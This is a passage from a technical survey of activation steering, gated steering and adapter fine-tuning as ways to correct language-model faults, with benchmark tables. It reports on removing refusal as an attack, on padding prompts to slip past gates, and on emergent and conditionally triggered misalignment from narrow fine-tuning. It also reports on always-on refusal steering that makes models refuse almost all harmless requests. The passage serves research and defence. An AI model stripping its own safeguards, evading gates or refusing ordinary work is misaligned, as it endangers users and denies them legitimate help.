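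Another experiment in the same study shows that an edit can change a model's internal state. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a position through a series of moves, then altered the stored position without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered position in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. In the first version, a function vector produced the wanted next position 64 per cent of the time. This was similar behaviour from a very different change, because at most 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the part of activation space that held the position.

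A vector that corrects a fault may therefore only be shifting the output. For example, a vector that stops needless questions might make all questions less likely without improving the model's ability to detect when it already has the detail, so the retention test is especially important for steering. The result also explains why an engineer cannot simply set the steering strength from the natural difference between two groups of prompts.

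The evidence covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. It also comes from function vectors, which are not ordinary differences of means. The study did not test correcting behaviour by removing a direction. Removal could not overshoot in the same way, because it subtracts at most the component that the activation already has along that direction.

### Side effects across safety behaviours

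*SteeringSafety* measures how steering one behaviour changes others. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to be less biased, then tested them on 18 datasets. Besides these target behaviours, the datasets covered reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

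Three of the methods use a difference of means as their direction. DIM removes the activations' component along this direction at every layer, ACE resets that component to its normal average at one layer, and CAA adds an offset along the direction at one layer, to the tokens after the instruction. PCA and LAT add offsets along directions in which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

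The benchmark measures success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. It measures side effects, called entanglement, as the root mean square of the changes on all other datasets, so improvements count as well as declines. The table gives success divided by entanglement, where higher is better, as a range over the three models.

| Method | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
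|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 6.0 to 9.7 | −1.0 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| DIM | 4.6 to 6.7 (two models) | −0.7 to 0.5 | 5.2 to 6.9 |
| CAA | 0.0 to 0.9 | 0.0 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 4.3 |
| PCA | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| LAT | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 8.4 |

ACE and DIM had the best ratios for removing refusal, and both work by removal. That fits the two-dimensional example but doesn't prove the point, since the methods also differ in their directions, layers and token positions. A low ratio can also mean that a method had little benefit rather than large side effects. LAT had high ratios for bias because its side effects were small, but its benefit was small too. No method achieved 20 per cent of the possible improvement on bias.

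The good ratios in the first column are for removing refusal, which is an attack because it makes a model comply with harmful requests. The ratios for reducing hallucination are much worse. Most are below 1, and several are negative, which means that hallucination increased.

Social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76 per cent, and removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination moved political answers 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2 per cent. However, the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, and Raj's results suggest that written solutions could have shown more damage.

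Without the limit on changes to ordinary predictions, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Anyone sweeping layers and strengths can apply the same limit, which requires only some unrelated prompts.

### Steering compared with a prompt

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* examines whether steering is worth its side effects when a prompt could achieve the same behaviour. It compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts that the model should include in its answers. Eleven measures of side effects cover fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, reading, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and two kinds of safety failure. The main figure is the average loss across these measures, with each loss expressed as a share of the measure's range.

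On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt also caused more side effects overall. A-PSR, which expressed the concept most strongly, learns its directions and varies its strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with average losses of 11 and 12 per cent of the range. The result hardly depends on how the measures are weighted. Some other method beat the prompt on both counts in less than 0.2 per cent of a million random weightings. This share rose to between 8 and 11 per cent when the weight fell mostly on a few measures.

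A smaller test on 50 concepts shows how simple steering compares. All figures are for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
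| Difference of means, as an offset | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Same method with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The plain difference of means had less than half the effect of the prompt and reduced relevance far more. Methods that learned their intervention generally did better than those that only computed a direction. In other languages, the concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but most methods did more damage.

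These results may understate how well steering would work for a typical correction, because the task is to insert a concept even where it doesn't belong, which makes some loss of relevance unavoidable. The study also fixed single-layer methods at layer 20, 48 per cent of the way through the larger model and 77 per cent through the smaller one. Testing other layers might have found a better one for the difference of means. However, the study chose the steering strengths in the table using the same English prompts that produced the English scores, which favours steering.

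Steering can outperform prompting on older models. Turner and colleagues report that steering with an offset lowered the toxicity of OPT, a 2022 model without instruction training, from 0.134 to 0.112, whereas a prompting baseline raised it to 0.200. Prompting works well on current models mainly because they have learned to follow instructions. There is a stronger case for steering when a model ignores an instruction, or when the fault being corrected is itself a failure to follow instructions.

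### What steering takes to operate

Steering needs access to the model's internals, so whoever hosts the model has to install a hook at the right layer in every running copy and make sure it acts on the intended tokens. If an update to the serving software removes the hook, the model's original behaviour returns, possibly without an error message.

Adding an offset to the activations takes negligible computation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shih and colleagues trained has a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions, so an offset at one layer takes 3,584 additions per token, compared with roughly 14 billion operations to run the model. An offset also takes up no room in the prompt, and an operator can change its strength between requests or use different settings for different users.

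Removing the hook ends the intervention at once, but earlier steering can still affect a conversation already under way. The text the model generated while steered remains in its context, and most serving software caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, including those computed during steering. To remove the cached effects, the operator has to clear the cache and reprocess the conversation with the unsteered model.

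Steering is attractive as a quick response to a newly discovered fault, or as an experiment before a more permanent change, because an operator can try a vector on a small share of requests and withdraw it within seconds if complaints rise. The loss of fluency can be small. In Turner and colleagues' results on Llama 3, steering raised the disfluency score only from 6.3 to 6.7, although it also lowered toxicity only from 0.114 to 0.108.

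A fixed vector, however, suits varied inputs poorly. The same offset can be too weak for one request, right for another and harmful for a third, and a direction for one trait often changes others too. Adjusting the strength reduces one of these errors only by increasing another. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem with a gate that sets the strength for each token, which takes about 7,000 operations per token and layer in a model of this width. A gate can leave inputs that need no correction unchanged, but when it applies the vector, everything entangled with the fault still changes as well.

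## Deciding when to intervene

A fixed steering vector acts as strongly on inputs that need no correction as on those that do. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered seven models towards refusal and tested them on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Without steering, Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 46 per cent of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. With the vector always on, it refused every harmful request but also 96 per cent of the harmless ones, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. When a gate applied the same vector only to prompts that resembled harmful ones, the model refused 91 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

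A gate adds one factor to the steering formula:

h′ = h + g(h)αd

The simplest gate is a yes-or-no test. It computes a score from the activation h and sets g(h) to 1 if the score passes a threshold θ, and to 0 otherwise. Side effects can therefore occur only on inputs where g(h) = 1.

A yes-or-no gate treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it. A learned gate can instead take any value between 0 and 1:

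g(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the vector w and the number b. The gate lets through 2 per cent of the steering vector when w·h + b is −4, half when it is 0, and 88 per cent when it is 2. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) train such a gate together with the steering vector in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*. Their training objective makes steered faulty activations resemble healthy ones and penalises the gate for opening on activations that are already healthy. The gate never closes completely, so healthy activations still receive a small push unless the engineer rounds low gate values down to zero.

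### Checking the prompt once

Lee and colleagues call their method conditional activation steering. It uses a yes-or-no gate with its own direction, the condition vector. To build one for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and matched each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which the centred averages varied most. Like the coarse gate in the first section, this gate checks the prompt once and then steers the whole reply or none of it. Its score is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector.

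The gate has three settings: the layer to check, the similarity threshold, and whether to steer when the similarity is above or below it. Lee and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of faults caught and the share of gate openings that are correct. In Hermes 2 Pro, the chosen gate opened when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for that model but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so each model needs its own search. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the method as a comparison, searches only the first 15 layers, or the first half of a shallower model, because Lee and colleagues had found early layers the most reliable.

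| Model | Harmful requests refused: unsteered | Always steered | Gated | Harmless requests refused: unsteered | Always steered | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46% | 100% | 91% | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19% | 98% | 83% | 1% | 92% | 2% |
| Zephyr Beta | 36% | 99% | 88% | 0% | 95% | 7% |
| Danube 3 | 46% | 77% | 70% | 1% | 46% | 2% |

### Correcting only low activations

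Activation capping needs no separate condition vector, because the component along the steering direction also determines when to steer. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant. When the activation's component along this direction falls below a floor τ, capping raises it to the floor:

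h′ = h + max(τ − dᵀh, 0)d

With the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and a floor of 1, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along d, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (0.8, −0.6) has a component of 0, so capping adds d once and produces (1.4, 0.2), whose component is 1. Capping never adds more than is needed to reach the floor. To suppress a fault that lies along d, an engineer can reverse the formula so that it sets a ceiling.

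To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured the component in 912,000 samples of role-played and ordinary replies. A floor at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harmful replies and preserving capabilities. This is also roughly the average for ordinary assistant replies, so the cap probably shifts many normal activations slightly too. The cap was useful only when applied at several layers at once. The best setting covered 8 of 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

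This setting reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60 per cent, without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the setting, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed whole conversations, including one in which a user became increasingly convinced of having discovered a new theory of AI sentience. The unsteered Qwen model encouraged the belief, but with the cap on it gave more cautious answers. The problem developed over many turns, so a check on the opening prompt could have missed it, whereas the cap acts on every token.

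### A learned strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, designed their gate by studying what a prompt does to activations. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, for example to flatter the user, and then computed the activations for the same reply with and without the instruction. The instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. Constant steering cannot reproduce this pattern. Their method, PSR (prompt steering replacement), therefore computes a strength for each token:

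g(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

This gate can be exactly zero and can exceed 1, so it controls how strongly to steer as well as when. In the main version, training adjusts w, b and the steering vector until the steered activations match those that the instruction produced. Heyman and Vandeputte train only on replies that show the wanted trait, and in their persona tests they also discard incoherent ones. No one has to label which tokens need steering, but the gate is trained to steer where a prompt would change the activations, which may not be where the fault arises. If no prompt can correct the fault, there are no successful replies to train on.

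In tests on three personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Steering a single layer with a constant strength scored 57, 50 and 49 out of 100 for the trait on three models. Learning a strength for each token raised these scores to 67, 75 and 61. With steering at every layer, constant strength scored 96, 91 and 84 and variable strength scored 93, 96 and 84, so varying the strength made little difference. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a constant push to the appropriate tokens. The variable all-layer method, A-PSR, had larger side effects than a prompt in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, so varying the strength by token does not ensure small side effects.

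### Steering when an answer is likely to fail

Some faults, such as mistakes in a long calculation, have no single direction to correct. In *Latent Reward Steering*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a small network, the reward model, to predict from the current activation whether the final answer will be right. Its input is a compressed version of the activation, with only ten numbers in the larger of two models. They trained it on worked solutions, labelling every step by whether the solution's final answer was correct.

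The gate opens if the predicted reward is below one threshold, or if the model's top token probability at the previous step was below another. The method then calculates the small change to the activation that would most increase the predicted reward and applies it, so the direction also varies from token to token. A later section describes another two-signal gate, which uses two probes to control an agent.

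Li and colleagues also tested the method without its gate. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 50 per cent unsteered, 45 per cent with constant intervention and 60 per cent with the gate. The gated version beat the ungated one on all six benchmarks for both models. Some of these benchmarks are small, and a ten-point gain on AIME24, which has 30 problems, is only three more correct answers.

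The gate still allowed some harmful changes. Among 398 matched solutions, the method turned 17.3 per cent from wrong to right and 7.8 per cent from right to wrong. Only 35.2 per cent had been right before steering, so the method made about 22 per cent of the correct answers wrong.

On 200 problems, the gate left 72.1 per cent of tokens unchanged, but the average time per problem rose from 115.3 to 156.2 seconds. The solutions were practically the same length as before, so the extra time came from the added computation. The reward model has to score every generated token, including those that need no change, and each correction takes further steps. Even when the final answer was right, the gate had opened 526 times on average. Conditional activation steering needs much less computation because it makes one comparison per prompt.

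### Rare faults and false alarms

When a fault is rare, most of a gate's firings can be false alarms, even if the gate looks accurate in testing. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 inputs (5 per cent) contain the fault. The gate catches 45 of them (90 per cent) but also fires on 19 of the other 950 (2 per cent), so about 30 per cent of its 64 firings are false alarms. The table shows results for the same gate when the fault is rarer.

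| Faulty inputs per 1,000 | Faults caught | False alarms | False alarms as a share of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | 19.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 96% |

The harm from these false alarms depends on how often steering breaks a healthy input. If steering repairs 80 per cent of the faults it reaches and breaks half of the healthy inputs it touches, close to the 56 per cent that Li and Li found on Phi-3.5-mini, then with 50 faults per 1,000 inputs the correction repairs 36 and breaks about 10. With 10 faults, it repairs 7 and breaks about 10, so it does more harm than good. Steering without the gate would break nearly 500 healthy inputs in either case.

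Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the gate would usually miss more faults. To keep false alarms at 30 per cent of firings when 10 inputs in 1,000 are faulty, the gate could fire on at most 0.38 per cent of healthy inputs.

Engineers commonly choose a threshold on a balanced test set, which hides this problem. Lee and colleagues, for example, maximised F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The hypothetical gate would have an F1 of 0.94 on such a set, but only 0.46 when 1 per cent of inputs contain the fault. An engineer should therefore choose the threshold on inputs that contain the fault about as often as in real use, or weight the test results to match that rate.

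### Testing the gate apart from the vector

When a gated correction fails, either the gate stayed shut or the vector did not work. To find out which, an engineer can first run the gate on labelled inputs with the steering strength set to zero and count the missed faults and false alarms, then steer the same inputs with the gate always open. *PatchBench* (2026) compares gated and always-on steering using the same refusal vector and strength, so any difference comes from the gate.

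Lee and colleagues' results show why it is useful to separate the gate's failures from those of the steering itself. Hermes 2 Pro refused 98 per cent of harmful requests with constant steering and 83 per cent with the gate, so most of the remaining failures came from the gate. In Danube 3, constant steering reached only 77 per cent, and the gate lowered this to 70. A better gate would probably recover only those seven points, and the rest would need a better steering vector or strength.

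Another useful comparison is a gate that opens exactly on the labelled faults. Such a gate is possible only in a test, but it shows how well the vector could work with perfect timing. If the fault persists even then, adjusting the threshold will not help.

A gate may also reduce side effects just because it steers the model less. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, control for this by fixing the vector, the strength and the share of tokens that a gate may steer, so gates differ only in which tokens they choose. One of their gates steers the tokens whose activations point least in the wanted direction. Another also keeps a running average of recent tokens, so a long drift leads to more steering than a single odd token. On two models and three target behaviours, both gates changed behaviour more than the others did at the same share of tokens, especially when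 that share was small. Eshraghi and colleagues also describe an earlier method that steers each token with a set probability, and a gate that does no better than this random selection is not choosing its tokens usefully.

In Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison, the constant and variable versions each learn their own vector, so the results show which complete method works better but not how much of the gain comes from the gate.

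### How gates fail

A gate misses a fault if it checks the activations before they show any sign of that fault. If a model answers a request properly but ends with a needless question, a gate that checked only the prompt may have had nothing to detect. Checking every token avoids this problem but creates many more chances for false alarms.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause many false alarms. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, examined Qwen3-32B in 31 languages at the layers that Lu and colleagues cap. English was the only language in which the model's average ordinary reply lay above the floor set from English data. In the other 30, the cap would push even ordinary replies, and would push them furthest in languages with little text online. They measured activations without running the cap, so its effect on the replies is unknown,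 and they used machine translations that no person had checked. They suggest a separate floor for each language, but that may not be enough, because the direction differs too. Its cosine similarity to the English direction was 0.91 in Spanish but only 0.38 in Swahili (1 means the same direction).

Engineers can choose what happens to inputs that the gate does not recognise. Lee and colleagues reversed a gate so that the model refused everything except requests on one permitted topic. The model also refused requests about topics absent from the gate's training data, such as gambling and malware, because they did not match the permitted one. The reversed gate worked better when the permitted topic was clearly distinct from the others. Such a gate suits a specialised assistant but would make a general one refuse many legitimate requests.

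People may also write inputs to mislead a gate, for example by padding a harmful request with harmless text, which might shift the model's activations enough to keep a prompt check from firing. Lu and colleagues' cap failed to prevent about 40 per cent of the harmful replies to jailbreaks, and those jailbreaks targeted the model's persona, not the cap. Attackers who know how the gate works and can try many prompts would probably do better, so a gate meant to stop misuse needs testing against people trying to get past it.

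## Training a small adapter

To train an adapter, an engineer supplies examples of the replies the model should give, and training adjusts the adapter to make those replies more likely. The engineer doesn't need to find a direction for the fault, as steering requires, or a signal that predicts when the fault will occur, as a gate requires. The engineer chooses the examples but has much less control over the rule the model learns from them.

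### How LoRA works

Suppose that a layer contains a weight matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which turns an input x into W₀x. As in the GPT-3 example in the first section, LoRA freezes this matrix and trains two thin ones. A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The output becomes

W₀x + (α/r)BAx

Here r is the rank, 8 in this example, and α is a fixed scaling constant unrelated to steering strength. A reduces x to eight numbers, and B expands them into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The adapter can therefore change the output only by adding combinations of B's eight columns.

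Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. The software runs the model on a training example and computes the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the wanted reply. It then calculates how a small change to each number in A and B would affect the loss, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with more examples.

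*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as r(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the lengths of the matrix's input and output. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. The frozen matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, so LoRA trains about 0.4 per cent as many. A complete adapter usually covers several matrices in each layer, each with its own A and B.

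Training an adapter takes less memory than full fine-tuning because Adam, a standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every number it trains, and an adapter has far fewer numbers to train. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A rank-4 adapter on two matrices per layer took up 35 megabytes of storage, so the model and a hundred such adapters fit in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

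After training, the engineer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into W₀. A separate adapter adds some computation for every token, but an operator can detach it, weaken it or use it for only some customers. With a merged adapter, the model runs at its original speed, but the change applies to every customer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that merging is impractical when one system serves many adapters for different purposes. Subtracting a merged adapter can also leave small rounding errors, so it makes sense to keep a correction separate until it passes its tests. If a second fault needs its own adapter, the engineer needs to test the two together, because Ostermann and colleagues report that LoRA adapters are hard to combine cleanly.

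### Why few parameters can have a large effect

The parameter count limits how many independent directions a change can have, but the change can still be large and affect many inputs. For example, suppose a rank-one adapter for two-dimensional inputs has A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (−3, 1) and α/r = 1. For the input (2, 1), Ax is 2 and the adapter adds (−6, 2), which is nearly three times as long as the input. For (0.8, −0.6), Ax is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. If training doubles both numbers in B, the effect doubles but the parameter count stays the same.

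In a real model, most inputs have some component along at least one row of A, so the adapter changes the output for nearly every token, and later layers process the changed vectors. This is why the small adapter described in the first section could ruin the model's answers on StepGame, a task that was not in the adapter's training examples.

### Training a change to activations

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, lies between steering and LoRA. Like steering, it changes the residual stream and leaves the weights alone. Like LoRA, it learns the change from examples. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) is called LoReFT:

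h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are r perpendicular unit vectors. Rh gives the current components of the activation h along these vectors, and Wh + b gives their new values. The formula replaces the current components with the new ones and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training sets R, W and b, where W is a small matrix separate from the model's weights.

With a single direction R = (0.6, 0.8), the activation h = (2, 1) has a component of 2. If Wh + b is 0.5, LoReFT produces (1.1, −0.2), the same result as ACE in the earlier steering example. Setting W to zero and b to 0.5 reproduces that ACE variant for every activation. Setting both to zero removes the component, and setting W equal to R adds a fixed offset. Training can also find settings in which the new value depends on the activation, as in learned gates.

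LoReFT acts at chosen layers on the first and last few tokens of the prompt, so the computation it adds does not grow with prompt length. *ReFT* reports that LoReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. At rank 8 and width 4,096, one LoReFT intervention has 65,544 trained parameters, almost the same as LoRA on one square matrix, so the saving must come from intervening in fewer places or at lower rank. The paper claims the best results among comparable methods on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding, though not on arithmetic. These tests measure how well a model learns a task, so they provide little evidence about whether LoReFT has fewer side effects.

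### Choosing the examples, the layers and when to stop

Training an adapter to stop a model from asking needless questions requires examples in which the request already contains the detail the model would ask for and the reply uses it. Training normally computes the loss only on the reply, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. The requests should vary in length, topic, wording and where the detail appears. Otherwise the adapter may learn to respond to one of these features instead of to the presence of the detail.

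The engineer can also supply the faulty reply to each request. Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors, ReFT and LoRA on such pairs of replies, making the wanted reply more likely and the original one less likely. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this inserted concepts into replies more successfully than training on the wanted replies alone, but less successfully than prompting.

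Examples of behaviour that must stay the same are just as important. If every training request contains the detail, the rule "never ask a question" fits the data as well as the intended rule does, so the training set also needs requests that leave out the detail, with replies that ask for it. The model's own good replies are a convenient source, because training on them should hardly change its behaviour. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) uses self-generated data as a comparison for this reason.

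The choice of layers can affect how far a learned behaviour spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. When the rates were converted to a scale on which 16, 50 and 84 per cent are equally spaced, the rate in the trained field and the rate in another field lay roughly on a straight line, even across different models. A steeper line means that the behaviour spreads more as the model learns it.

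When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers, the line was steeper for the first three than for the last three in 48 of 50 comparisons. From medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If 10 per cent of the repair advice is unsafe when 50 per cent of the medical advice is, then when the medical rate reaches 84 per cent, the repair rate would be about 26 per cent with the steeper slope and about 18 per cent with the shallower one. For sycophancy, however, the choice of layers made practically no difference. The best layers for steering were in the middle of the model, so a layer search done for steering is a poor guide to which layers to train.

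In the same study, shorter training, a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the target behaviour. If corrections behave the same way, which the study did not test, stopping early would preserve necessary questions only by leaving more needless ones.

An engineer can save the adapter at intervals, measure target effect and retention on the selection examples, and keep the earliest version that passes both thresholds. If no version passes both, the engineer should change the examples or the layers before trying more training settings. Training loss cannot replace these measurements, because it can keep falling while the model only memorises the wording of the replies.

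### When training finds a broader rule

The main hazard of training is that the model learns a broader rule than the engineer intended. Betley and colleagues found a severe case in 2025, now known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, with no comment revealing the flaws, then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

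The effect also appeared in an open model that Betley and colleagues trained with rank-32 LoRA, but in only 4.7 per cent of its coherent answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two controls that did not produce it, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code, since the code in the original training data was also insecure. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version also misbehaved when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, a behaviour the original questions had missed.

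One proposed explanation is that a broad rule is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which different narrow training sets moved models towards a shared representation of misalignment. The researchers argued that the broad solution has a lower loss and is more stable than one confined to the task. In this account, the model already learned to represent a malicious character in its original training, and strengthening that representation takes less change than learning when to write insecure code.

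Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that a small adapter can encourage this shortcut. On Qwen2.5-32B, low-rank LoRA training on the insecure code made 3.4 per cent of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning had enough capacity to learn the coding task without the general character. But full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in about 22 to 24 per cent of answers. Mukherjee and colleagues, who also used openly harmful advice, found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

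Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, carried out a much larger test in November 2026. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then measured eight behaviours with 3,202 test items. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good replies. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

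(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour. The average shift across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The controls had average shifts near zero, so the changes came from the content of the bad replies rather than from fine-tuning in general. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because of its unusual design, in which LoRA reached the attention matrices in only 16 of 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

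The study also shows that a short test can easily miss a broad change. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the adapters trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 misaligned answers, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of adapters with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A side-effect test for an adapter therefore needs to measure several behaviours separately.

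Adding good examples does not necessarily remove the broader rule a model learns from bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent when a system prompt told it to answer inside a Python template. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7 per cent of its answers about boredom on a fishing trip were misaligned.

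An adapter meant to stop needless questions could go wrong in the same way. If all the corrected examples concern travel and all the retention examples concern cooking, the model may learn to stop asking about travel and keep asking about cooking. Each topic and format should appear in both sets, so that the right reply depends only on whether the detail is present.

### Adding a trait's vector during training

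Preventative steering is meant to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait during adapter training or any other fine-tuning. It uses a persona vector, which is a steering direction for a trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract this vector from only a written description of the trait. The software has the model reply under contrasting instructions, such as the evil and kind system prompts that *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions, and takes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of replies, as in ordinary steering.

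During fine-tuning, the engineer adds this vector to the activation at every token, like an ordinary steering offset. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) notes that the engineer removes it at deployment. The vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training to keep that trait from being built into the weights. Suppose the training replies contain useful facts and flattery. Ordinary training reduces the loss by changing the weights to produce both. If the vector already supplies the flattery, changing the weights to produce it reduces the loss less, so removing the vector should also remove most of the flattery.

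Steering a model away from a trait during training can strengthen the trait. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misalignment direction, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. The increase appeared with three training seeds, and steering along random directions did not cause it. One plausible reason is that training had to push the weights further towards the trait to offset the steering.

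Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors and preventative steering in 2025. In a follow-up, Chen and Arditi write that the original method suppressed an unwanted trait when a model was trained on data that would normally teach it, and largely preserved MMLU accuracy. For the follow-up, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Its accuracy on these facts rose from 6 to 93 per cent, but learning them also made it hallucinate more.

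Chen and Arditi compared two ways of returning hallucination to its original level, each applied at every layer. Subtracting the vector after training reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during training, known as preventative steering, left fact accuracy at 79 per cent and MMLU scores unchanged. Preventative steering also had a negligible effect on MMLU scores when the training data did not teach an unwanted trait. Chen and Arditi did not test whether it affected refusals of harmful requests.

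### The November 2026 audit

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* examined those refusals in November 2026. The study trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination. It compared fine-tuning without steering, fine-tuning with preventative steering, and steering the original model without fine-tuning. Steering acted on one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

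The audit used three benchmarks to measure safety in the fine-tuned models. HarmBench gives the share of harmful requests that succeed, StrongREJECT scores harmful replies against a rubric, and the audit used XSTest here to count how often a model complied with unsafe prompts. It also measured the trait itself, coherence and MMLU. The table breaks down the result mentioned earlier, that preventative steering against hallucination reduced harmful replies far more than it reduced hallucination.

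| Model | HarmBench success, strength 0 | HarmBench success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

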